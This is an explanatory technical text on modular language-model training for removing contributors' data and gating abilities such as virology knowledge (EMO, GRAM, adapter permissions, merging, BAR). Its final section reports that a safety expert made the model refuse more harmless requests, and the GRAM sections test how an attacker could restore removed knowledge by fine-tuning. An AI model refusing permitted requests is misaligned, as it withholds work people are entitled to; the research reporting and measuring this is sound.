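The program then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and chooses each token's experts from the pool. The pool can differ between documents. Because the program draws the pool size $d$ at random for each document, the model learns to work with groups of many sizes.

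This rule conflicts with load balancing, a common part of training that penalises the model when some experts receive far more tokens than others. Developers often compute the penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. EMO computes it over many documents, so different documents can use different experts while the total load stays even.

EMO has 128 experts per layer, one of which is always on, and uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens and trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on the same data. They describe the two full models as equally good, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of five groups of tests, for example 57.9 against 59.7 on tests that require written answers. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, 42.8 against 42.4.

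The difference was much larger when the models kept only the experts that the router used most for a given subject. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost more than 10. With 12.5%, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. A few example questions were enough to choose suitable experts.

Ai2's model announcement, *EMO* (2026), illustrates the difference with a health article. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, nearly all the article's tokens in EMO fell into a group for health and medicine. In the standard model, the largest share fell into a group for possessives and definite articles, along with tokens from any text that uses "the" or "your" a lot.

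Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts to keep gambling or adult content out of products for children. Their main tests measure how well the model handles a subject with the right experts, but not what it can still do without them, so the tests do not show that switching experts off would keep this content out. They also trained a group of 32 experts further on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but did not perform as well as the group used alone.

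Even successful grouping would not fully separate the newspaper's articles from other data. They would probably share a pool with news from public websites, since the router groups text by similarity and has no information about owners. The attention layers and the always-on expert also learn from every document. The pools are often large because the program draws the pool size $d$ evenly between 8 and 127, so an average document can use about half of the experts.

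### How GRAM uses labels

Developers can also specify which parameters each piece of training data may change, a method called gradient routing that Alex Cloud and others proposed in 2024. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, including Cloud, built on it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They want to give potentially dangerous abilities only to users with a legitimate need. A vaccine laboratory might get a model with advanced knowledge of virology, while the public gets the same model with that part switched off.

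Every layer in GRAM has a large feed-forward network, the core module, and several small ones, the auxiliary modules. Each auxiliary module has a particular subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the modules that are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The core module is $E_1$, and $m_1$ is always 1. For an auxiliary module, $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router. During training, the label on a batch of text determines which modules run and which parameters change. In the table, "core parameters" include the core module and everything else the modules share, such as the attention layers.

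| Batch | Modules that run | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random auxiliary module | All core parameters and any auxiliary module that runs |
| Virology text | Core and virology | Virology module always, core parameters sometimes |

Three settings control the process:

- The auxiliary factor determines how often the program draws text from each special subject. A value of 3 means three times as often as its share of the data.
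- Auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$, is the probability that a batch on a special subject also changes the core parameters.
- Core robustness, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the probability that a random auxiliary module runs on a batch of general text. This helps the core work both with and without the modules.

DEMix, the 2022 design by Suchin Gururangan and others, also assigned experts by label, but it had no core module and gave each kind of text one expert of the same size. The attention layers still learned from all the text, but each expert had to learn separately whatever feed-forward layers contribute to basic language ability, which is a serious handicap for an expert with little text.

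### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues mainly measure how well a model predicts text from a given subject. They convert its loss into a compute ratio, which compares it with an ordinary model trained on all the data, the baseline. First they fit a curve to the baseline's loss $L$ after $s$ training steps:

$$L(s) = A(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

The fitted values of $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ differ from subject to subject. The team uses the curve to find the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the model under test, and divides that step by the step at which the curve reaches the baseline's final loss.

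Suppose, with invented numbers, that $A = 10$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and that the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. Its final loss on virology text is about 3.71. With the virology module off, the GRAM model has a loss of 4.0, which the baseline reached after $(10/4)^{10}$ steps, or about 9,500. The compute ratio is therefore about 0.48, which means that the GRAM model without the module predicts virology text about as well as the baseline did a little less than halfway through its training.

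The loss in this example rose by only 8%, so a ratio of 0.48 does not mean that half the knowledge of virology is gone. In practice, the ratio for a removed subject will not fall to zero, because general text teaches a model grammar and a good deal of biology. The fairest comparison is with data filtering, where another model is trained from scratch without the text on that subject.

### Removing topics from children's stories

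The first test used about 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. They also tested how easily someone could restore a removed topic by briefly training the model further (fine-tuning) on 128 passages from that topic.

The researchers compared GRAM with data filtering, DEMix, LoRA adapters and MaxEnt. For the LoRA method, they trained a base model on general stories only and then added an adapter for each topic. MaxEnt, a form of unlearning, changes a finished model so that its predictions on the unwanted topic become as uncertain as possible.

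| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In the last two columns, lower numbers mean better removal. GRAM came very close to data filtering in all four columns, while fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt. DEMix has the lowest scores for removed topics only because it learned so little of anything. A design without a core module does worst when topics have few stories, as the four special topics did, so the result does not show that DEMix fails with large, evenly sized sets of text.

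One of the topics was encounters with aliens. Roland and colleagues had the models continue a story that hinted at aliens, in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a whirring sound outside his home. Samuel met a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on. With it off, the model could still tell a story, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The separation weakened only slightly when the team went from four special topics to 20 while keeping the total amount of special text fixed. The ratio stayed at around 0.88 for general stories and around 0.9 for kept topics. The ratio for removed topics rose modestly, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74.

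### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text. They added 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and another 40 million of code in the programming language Lisp. The Lisp code represented unusual or private code that a code host might hold. The general text included scientific papers on other subjects, so that a model could not do better on the added papers just by learning what papers look like.

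GRAM again roughly matched data filtering, both on general text and on the subjects that the team kept or removed. Filtering took five training runs, one for each combination of subjects tested, and GRAM took one run at the cost of an ordinary model. The LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM when only one was on. (The team also ran several modules together.)

To test recovery, they fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, or 1.3% of the original special text. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. The test represents an attacker with limited means. Someone with far more virology text could teach the subject to any model, even one trained without any virology text.

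Real collections of text rarely have complete labels. In a separate test on models with 400 million parameters, the team removed half of the labels. Data filtering and the LoRA method had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so unlabelled virology papers were used to train the shared parameters. GRAM ran and updated all its modules on unlabelled text. With the special modules off, its average ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. On general text it scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

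Roland and colleagues suspect that the cause is an effect called absorption in earlier work on gradient routing. Once labelled papers have made the virology module good at virology, learning from similar unlabelled papers tends to happen there too. They have not tested this explanation directly. They also changed the module sizes for this test, so the 0.60 comes from a slightly different design than the other results.

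The pattern held as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with larger models trained on more text. With both GRAM and data filtering, the larger the model, the further its performance on a removed subject fell behind the baseline. A likely reason is that small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning general English, which they can learn from other text. Larger models already know the English and improve more by learning virology.

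The evidence is thinner at the top of this range because each method was run only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, instead of three times. GRAM's score on kept virology was also unexpectedly high at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. At smaller sizes they had drawn additional special text to make up for a weakness in the old procedure, and they did not reduce the amount when they fixed that weakness. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, the new procedure alone raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. The results evidently depend heavily on such details, and the models are still far smaller than leading commercial ones.

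All these models had also finished only the first stage of training. Developers normally then train a model to follow instructions and behave well, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or blur the separation. They mostly measured loss, which usually predicts performance on practical tasks but may miss something. They also expect that no method will separate abilities that overlap heavily. Much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines would also help someone make a biological weapon, so removing one kind of knowledge may unavoidably damage the other.

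### Isolating a capability without isolating the data

GRAM can remove most of a specialized ability while the text that taught it still influences the rest of the model. In the 800-million-parameter test, auxiliary spread was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also changed the core parameters. The training program sampled virology text at three times its share of the data, for a total of about 120 million tokens, counting repeats. Roughly 60 million of those tokens therefore helped shape parameters that stay on for every user, and deleting the virology module does not reverse those changes.

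The virology module's parameters also depend on cybersecurity papers, because the module learns alongside a core that those papers have already changed. General text can change the module too, because of the core robustness setting. GRAM therefore fails the isolation condition for premise 1 (origin).

A developer could restore isolation by setting both $p_{\text{as}}$ and $p_{\text{cr}}$ to zero. Setting only $p_{\text{as}}$ to zero is not enough, because the virology module would still sometimes run while the core learned from general text, and its output would affect the core's gradient. Roland and colleagues varied each setting on the children's stories but kept the other above zero, so they did not measure how well a fully isolated version would work.

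The results show why a developer might prefer to let special text into the core. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it made removal worse, raising the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The institute would therefore have to give up some performance to keep a promise to the newspaper. The newspaper could not easily tell from the finished model which setting the institute had used.

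Someone worried about misuse can reasonably accept GRAM's compromise, because a few remaining traces hardly matter if a model without the virology module is no more useful to an attacker than one that never saw the papers. The traces do matter for consent (premise 2), because a newspaper that agreed to a removable module has not necessarily agreed to let its articles permanently improve the rest of the model. A model could also do badly on medical text in general and still have memorised a sentence from a patient's discharge letter, which would barely affect the average loss over thousands of documents.

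The half-labelled test shows most clearly that data can influence a model's core parameters without making the core good at the subject. Every unlabelled virology paper changed those parameters, yet the model did poorly on virology once its special modules were off. If absorption is the right explanation, the virology module also learned from papers that nobody had assigned to it.

For the same reason, an expert's specialisation does not show where its training data came from. An expert that handles only election news may have learned from the newspaper, its competitors, public websites or all of them. To establish this, the institute needs a record of which data could change which parameters at every step of training.

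The LoRA adapters that Roland and colleagues used for comparison come closer to meeting this requirement. They trained the base on general text only, froze it, and then trained each adapter on one special subject mixed with general text. If the labels are right, virology papers affect only the virology adapter. This guarantee also fails when half the labels are missing, because the base was trained on the unlabelled papers.

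## Adapters and merged weights

An adapter trained on a frozen base can meet the isolation condition for premise 1 (origin) as fully as a FlexOlmo expert does, with far fewer parameters. Merging saves even more, because only one ordinary model has to run. Problems arise when the institute switches on several adapters at once, or wants to remove one contribution from a merged model.

### A library of adapters

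A LoRA adapter adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. When the layer runs, $A$ reduces the input vector to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $B$ then expands them to full length. The adapter can therefore react to only $r$ different patterns in its input.

An institute could keep a library with one such adapter for each dataset. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, needed 95 gigabytes to store 2,500 adapters for a 700-million-parameter model, or 38 megabytes each. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate adapters for different roles become expensive to maintain as the roles multiply, and fragment knowledge the roles could share. The fragmentation seems to be a bigger problem than disk space and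 is harder to avoid, since two hospitals' adapters would each have to learn the same medical abbreviations from their own hospital's letters.

### Adapters as permissions

Much of the research on adapter libraries concerns access control within an organisation, where different employees may see different documents. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, gave this requirement an exact form. They divide the training data $D$ into security domains $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and each user has an access policy $a$, which lists the domains the user may see. A model $M$ satisfies non-interference if, for every query $x$ and every alternative dataset $D'$,

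$$d_j = d'_j \text{ for all } j \in a \;\Rightarrow\; M_D(a, x) = M_{D'}(a, x)$$

In other words, if someone replaced every document the user may not see and retrained the model, the user would still get each possible answer with the same probability. The isolation conditions for FlexOlmo require the same of a configuration $S$, except that the replaced documents are those of the contributors who are switched off.

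Tiwari and colleagues trained a small expert for each domain and used a gate to choose the most relevant experts among those the user may access. If the gate learned from all the data, as an ordinary router does, its choice among the permitted experts could reveal something about the forbidden documents, so they designed gates that use information only from the permitted domains. They tested the design on two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, with Reddit communities and code repositories as the domains. Compared with training on public data alone, it improved perplexity by 38% on text and by 44% to 62% on code. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The design added at most 1.9% to the response time when the experts ran in parallel.

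Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to LoRA in *AdapterSwap*. In their motivating example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at the same hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The program answers the cardiologist using adapters trained on patient records, and the finance officer using adapters trained on payroll and supply costs. In their experiments, they treated 21 websites as separate access groups and trained an adapter on each. They then gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half.

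| Base model | All adapters permitted, best one used | Right adapter forbidden | All permitted, best two averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding the right adapter clearly works. But Fleshman and colleagues chose this test because it detects whether a model remembers particular training documents, so the low figures in the first column reflect good recall more than general skill. In the last column, averaging the two best adapters gave worse results than withholding the right one for three of the four models, even though the right one was among the two at least 82% of the time.

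The program that chooses the adapters also falls slightly short of non-interference. It turns each query into a vector, projects it onto a few dimensions that best separate the 21 groups, and ranks the adapters by how close their documents are to the query. It ranked the right adapter first for 69% to 81% of documents. Since Fleshman and colleagues fitted the projection to samples from all the groups, forbidden documents can influence the ranking of the permitted adapters. An institute could fix this by refitting the projection without the forbidden group, which takes little computation.

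*AC-LoRA*, a more recent system for company chatbots, needs no such shared projection. It stores each adapter with vectors of the documents it was trained on, and compares these vectors with the query to select among the permitted adapters. It then uses the similarity scores to combine the adapters' responses, without a trained router. On two datasets, it matched or exceeded other methods of mixing LoRA adapters.

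In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) use a secret key to choose between adapters. An organisation trains one adapter on its raw documents and another on the same documents with names and other personal details masked. The user's key becomes a single token at the start of the prompt, and a small network chooses the adapter using only the vector at that position. Tokens in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so nothing the user writes after the key can change the choice. In their tests, the network chose the correct adapter every time, and the extra step added less than 4% to the response time. The organisation can revoke a stolen key by replacing it and refitting the small network.

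Revoking a key stops a user's access, but the documents still influence both adapters. Masking names does not prevent this, because the second adapter still learned from the same people's letters. If a patient withdraws consent, the organisation needs to delete both adapters or retrain them without that patient's letters.

A switch can also look like removal when there is no separate component for it to turn off. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a small fixed matrix $C_k$ into an adapter, so that the update becomes $BC_kA$. Each $C_k$ makes an image classifier behave as if it had forgotten a particular class of pictures. However, the method trains $A$ and $B$ jointly on all the data, including the pictures to be forgotten, so changing $C_k$ changes how the classifier handles those pictures but does not remove their influence on $A$ and $B$.

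### Two adapters at once

The clinic that wants the hospital's and the code host's adapters together needs more than a correct choice of one. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, compared three ways to serve a user who may access several domains:

- Activate runs all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs in each layer.
- Merge combines the adapters' weights into one adapter beforehand.
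- Union trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination of domains.

They measured how far exact-match accuracy on a domain's questions dropped when they used other domains' adapters instead of its own. A large drop means the domain's own adapters hold knowledge the others lack. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the drop reached about 50 percentage points with one domain at a time. With two domains and the Llama 3.1 model, it was 20 points for Activate, 18 for Merge and 59 for Union. Activate failed beyond two domains and Merge declined more gradually, while Union still worked beyond four.

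Non-linear functions in the network help to explain the losses. A common one turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit receives −1.0 from the base, the hospital's adapter adds 1.6, and the newspaper's adds nothing. With the hospital's adapter alone, the unit receives 0.6 and outputs 0.6. If the program averages the two adapters, they add only 0.8, so the unit receives −0.2 and outputs zero. Averaging has therefore removed the hospital adapter's whole effect on the unit's output, not half of it. Adding the adapters at full strength would preserve this signal but could activate other units that neither adapter activates alone.

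Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, also attribute the interference to these shared non-linear steps. They thought a merging rule that treats the direction and size of each adapter's update separately might reduce it, but the rule did no better than plain averaging. This comparison is weak evidence about merging rules because both results were close to zero. On three SimpleQA subjects, a single adapter raised Llama's accuracy from 0.7% to 12.4%, but merging two or three adapters gave about 0.5% across the combinations tested.

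Union avoids interference by training each adapter on a combination of domains together instead of training the domains separately. The contributors therefore have to pool their data, which the hospital may have no right to do. Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, and each domain belongs to 512 of them, though Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer. The institute can still remove the influence of the hospital's letters by deleting every adapter trained on them, and it can keep the other adapters. But if an adapter was trained on both hospital letters and newspaper articles, the institute can no longer use it to link a harmful sentence to one of the two sources, and premise 5 (responsibility) requires that link.

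Jayaraman and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell from the model's confidence on a passage which domain was switched on. One standard test scored between 0.90 and 1.00 across five datasets with Llama (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They treat high scores as a good result because the scores show that the adapters differ. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues got about 0.65 on the same kind of measure and treat anything above chance as a privacy risk. Both interpretations are reasonable. The permission system keeps outsiders away from the hospital's adapter, but a permitted user may still be able to find out whose letters trained it.

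### One weight and three merging recipes

Merging combines the contributions once, before anyone uses the model. It works best when the models have not moved far apart. Song and Zheng give a bound for the average of two models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{s}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $s$ is an upper bound on how sharply it curves. The last term is usually small for two fine-tuned copies of the same base model and can be very large for models without a common starting point.

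Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model. The hospital's training raises it by 0.4 and the newspaper's lowers it by 0.2, so the entries for that weight in their task vectors are 0.4 and −0.2. Without the hospital, the merged weight should be 0.8.

Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and others introduced, adds the task vectors to the base. With both vectors at full weight, the result is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. Subtracting the hospital's 0.4 gives 0.8, the same result as merging without the hospital's vector.

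Averaging the two models gives 1.1. The hospital's change of 0.4 counts only half in the average, so subtracting its share of 0.2 leaves 0.9. This is still wrong because the newspaper's change also counts only half. To reach 0.8, the institute has to rescale the remaining change from −0.1 to −0.2, which is easy if it knows how many models were averaged.

TIES, a 2023 method by Prateek Yadav and others, is designed to stop contributors' changes from cancelling each other out. It sets the smallest entries in each task vector to zero, then determines for each weight whether the positive or the negative changes are larger in total, and averages only the changes with that sign. If both entries in the example survive the first step, the positive change is larger, at 0.4 against 0.2, so TIES drops the newspaper's change and the merged weight is 1.4.

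| Recipe | Merged weight | After subtracting the hospital's share | Merge without the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Averaging | 1.1 | 0.9, or 0.8 after rescaling | 0.8 |
| TIES | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Subtraction fails for TIES because the hospital's data also caused the merge to discard the newspaper's change of −0.2. Removing the hospital's data should restore that change, but the merged weight contains no trace of it. The institute can still get the correct weight by rerunning TIES on the stored task vectors without the hospital's. In general, components remain separable after merging if the institute keeps the task vectors and reruns the merge, or if the merge is linear and the institute knows the coefficients it used.

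Even with task arithmetic, a removed task vector can still have a small influence on the merged model if it affected the choice of scale for the other vectors. Developers usually choose the scale on a small validation set, as *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (2026) describes. If the institute picked the scale that worked best with the hospital's vector included, it should choose the scale again after removing that vector.

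Averaging adapters' $B$ matrices and $A$ matrices separately creates products such as $B_1A_2$, which belong to neither contributor. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by averaging the complete products $B_iA_i$, but they then compress the result to a low rank. All the adapters in the average affect which patterns the compression keeps, so subtracting one afterwards does not undo its effect.

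### Removing one of 2,500 contributors

Storing every task vector takes a lot of space when thousands of contributors have each trained a full copy of the model. Kuo and colleagues keep only the sum of the vectors. When a contributor asks for removal, the researchers repeat that contributor's training to get the same vector, then subtract it from the sum. Apart from rounding, the result is the model they would have built without this contributor, so the method achieves exact unlearning for the fine-tuning data. It cannot remove anything the base model had already learned.

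Reproducing the vector to the last digit requires the same training data, random seeds, software and hardware, as well as deterministic calculations. A hospital that has already deleted a patient's letters could therefore no longer reproduce the vector trained on them. Storing the finished vector until the hospital withdraws would be safer, and with small adapters it would take little space.

Plain merging loses a lot of accuracy at this scale. Some methods recover it with a mask for each contributor, a list of ones and zeros that determines which merged changes apply to that contributor's queries. Existing masks depend on the merged model, and therefore on every contributor's data. If one of 500 contributors left, the institute would have to retrain the other 499 models to rebuild the masks, which would take 9,980 training steps, 20 for each model.

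SIFT-Masks, a method by Kuo and colleagues, fixes a random sign for every weight before anyone trains. Each contributor may change a weight only in the direction of its sign, and the training program resets any other change to zero. Each contributor's mask marks the weights they changed, so it depends only on their own data and the public signs. Suppose the sign for the weight in the example is positive. The hospital contributes 0.4, the newspaper contributes nothing, and the merged weight is 1.4, as with TIES. Subtracting 0.4 gives 1.0, as before, but here the result is correct because the newspaper would have contributed nothing even without the hospital.

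In the largest test, 2,500 Reddit users each contributed an adapter, and the task was to identify which of 20 communities a comment came from.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for every user | 0.86 | 95 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 0.82 | 3.01 GB |
| One adapter trained on all users' data | 0.74 | 38 MB |
| Plain merging | 0.59 | 38 MB |

SIFT-Masks was four points less accurate than separate adapters but more accurate than training on the pooled data. Its advantage over pooled training comes from applying the mask of the user who wrote the comment, which largely restores that user's own model. A new user has no mask and gets the plain merged model, as does a user who has left. The 0.82 figure is therefore a good estimate for a service that gives each contributor a personal version. For a clinic that wants one model with the abilities of several contributors, the 0.59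 figure may be a better guide. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where users' data are more alike, pooled training did better than SIFT-Masks.

Merging also takes more computation at the start. With 500 users, Kuo and colleagues needed 10,000 training steps in total, compared with up to 800 for one model trained on everything. Each removal then takes 20 steps instead of complete retraining. If that retraining takes the full 800 steps, merging takes less computation overall from the twelfth removal onward. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were simple classification, so the loss from merging thousands of contributions to a large general-purpose model is still unknown.

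### Merging models that are already merged

All these ways of removing a contribution depend on one institute holding the ingredients. Once it publishes a merged model, other developers can use that model as an ingredient in their own. Song and Zheng report that toolkits such as MergeKit let people without specialist knowledge merge models, and that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

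Suppose the institute publishes the merged weight of 1.2 from task arithmetic, and another developer averages the model with a chat model in which the weight is 1.6. The result is 1.4, and averaging halves the hospital's share from 0.4 to 0.2. The developer can still remove that share by subtracting 0.2, but only if they have the hospital's vector and a record of both recipes.

A third developer then uses TIES to merge this model with one in which the weight is 0.7. Relative to the original base, the changes are +0.4 and −0.3, so TIES keeps the positive one and the weight stays at 1.4. Without the hospital, the changes would have been +0.2 and −0.3, and the weight would have been 0.7. The hospital's remaining share of 0.2 therefore changed the final weight by 0.7. Nobody could calculate this from the hospital's vector alone, and the third developer may not know that the hospital took part.

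Licences can get lost along the same chain. Many models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, have licences that forbid commercial use, but a buyer who has only the merged file cannot tell which models went into it or on what terms, because its weights are in the same format as any other model's. Tracing the hospital's contribution would require every developer in the chain to publish the exact versions of the models they used, the merging recipe, including the weight given to each model, and each model's licence. If one developer's record is missing, the later records lead back only to a model of unknown origin. Publishing the hospital's adapter as a separate file avoids much of this difficulty until someone merges it into the base model and publishes the result.

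## Safety and other behaviour as components

News articles, medical letters and code mostly give a model knowledge and skills. A usable model must also follow instructions, operate other programs and refuse dangerous requests. Developers usually teach these behaviours last, to the whole model at once. According to Ai2, changing one behaviour in ordinary training tends to break others. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to train them separately with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), described in *Train Separately, Merge Together*.

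### How BAR trains and merges experts

The team started from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already chat and follow instructions. They wanted to add mathematics, code, safety and tool use (writing structured requests to other programs, such as search engines).

As in FlexOlmo, each domain expert trains beside a frozen anchor expert, a copy of the chat model's feed-forward network meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. The domain expert starts from a version of that network taken before the model learned to chat, and it trains in up to three stages.

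| Stage | What the training does | Domains | Shared layers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Predicts up to 50 billion tokens of specialised text | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates example conversations | All four | Embedding table and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts problems and reinforces answers that a program marks as correct | Mathematics, code | All, including attention |

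FlexOlmo keeps the shared layers frozen throughout, but this did not work for teaching new behaviour. To use tools, a model has to produce special tokens that mark a request to another program, and it cannot learn them if the embedding table and output layer never change. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 with those layers unfrozen but only 20.3 with them frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also made no progress while the shared layers were frozen. Morrison and colleagues suspect that feed-forward networks can absorb most new knowledge, while new behaviour also requires changes in attention.

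To merge the experts, the team placed the anchor and the four domain experts side by side and averaged the shared layers from the four training runs. They then trained only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning examples, drawn from all the domains.

### Scores and upgrades

Morrison and colleagues used 19 tests in seven categories. The overall score in the table also includes knowledge and reasoning scores, which changed little in most of the models.

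| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining on all domains, without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retraining on all domains, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
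| Averaging whole models after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

BAR came within 1.4 points of full retraining, and code accounted for almost all of the difference. Averaging whole models produced a model that barely worked, probably because mid-training had moved them too far apart. Averaging models without mid-training scored 36.9.

Adding the new experts weakened the old abilities, however, even though the anchor expert was supposed to prevent this. BAR's chat score is ten points below the initial model's, while retraining lowered the score by only five or six.

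The upgrade test gives stronger evidence that domains can be handled separately. When the team replaced an older code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the merged model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 1.9 points. A better mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2 and changed no other category by more than 1.1 points.

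Upgrades like these also save computation. Suppose a developer adds four domains one at a time, and each takes the same amount of computation to train. Retraining on everything at each step takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds of domain training. BAR takes four, plus a short round of router training after each.

### What remains after deleting an expert

If $\phi_i$ stands for the shared layers after training on domain $i$, the merged model with $k$ domain experts uses

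$$\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

Suppose one attention weight starts at 1.00. Reinforcement learning moves it to 1.11 in the code run and to 0.97 in the mathematics run. The tool-use and safety runs leave it at 1.00 because their fine-tuning does not change attention weights. Averaging the four runs sets the weight to 1.02. If the developer then deletes the code expert, the weight stays at 1.02, although averaging only the other three runs would have given 0.99.

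The code data have therefore changed layers that every remaining expert uses. In a model of this size, the shared layers hold roughly 3 billion parameters, compared with about a million in the router that FlexOlmo optionally tunes. Morrison and colleagues designed BAR for cheap updating and make no claims about withdrawal. But an institute that used the design for its contributors could not remove one contributor's influence just by deleting an expert.

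The institute could instead rebuild the model. Before merging, each expert and its version of the shared layers depend only on that domain's data and on material common to all the runs, so they meet the isolation condition for premise 1 (origin). If the institute keeps all the versions, it can average them again without the departing contributor's version and retrain the router. The model page for Ai2's *BAR* lists separate models for all four domains, so outsiders can do this too.

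Training the router raises a different problem because it gathers examples from every domain in one place. A hospital whose letters must stay on its computers could not supply its 5%. The institute might substitute similar public examples, as FlexOlmo's router tuning does, but Morrison and colleagues did not test this.

*MixtureKit* (2025) describes another method, Branch-Train-Stitch, which avoids the averaging by keeping every separately trained model intact inside the combined one. Deleting a model therefore leaves no trace of it in averaged layers, but the combined model has to store a full copy of the network for each contributor.

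The upgrade test suggests that the trace in BAR has little effect on ordinary performance. Replacing the code expert also replaced its share of the averaged layers, and the other scores hardly changed. As with GRAM, these scores cannot rule out a memorised passage.

### Where the safety comes from

Adding the safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, but adding only the mathematics expert had already raised it from 51.3 to 69.5. Mathematics training does not seem to have caused that earlier rise. An expert fine-tuned on mathematics alone scored 43.2 for safety, below the initial model, while one also trained on general conversations scored 72.7. All four experts were trained on those conversations, so the data they shared accounts for much of the model's safety.

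The safety expert's credit therefore depends on when it is added. It accounts for 19 of the 43 points gained when added last. But it reached 94.6 when paired with only the anchor, so it would have received credit for the whole gain if the team had added it first.

The average also obscures a drawback. Four of the five safety tests mainly check whether the model refuses harmful requests. The fifth uses harmless requests from WildJailbreak to check for needless refusals, and a higher score means fewer of them.

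| Test | BAR without the safety expert | BAR with the safety expert | Retraining without mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 62.8 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| TrustLLM | 63.3 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| WildGuard | 77.6 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| Do Anything Now | 72.0 | 97.0 | 92.3 |
| Harmless requests | 98.8 | 88.0 | 98.8 |

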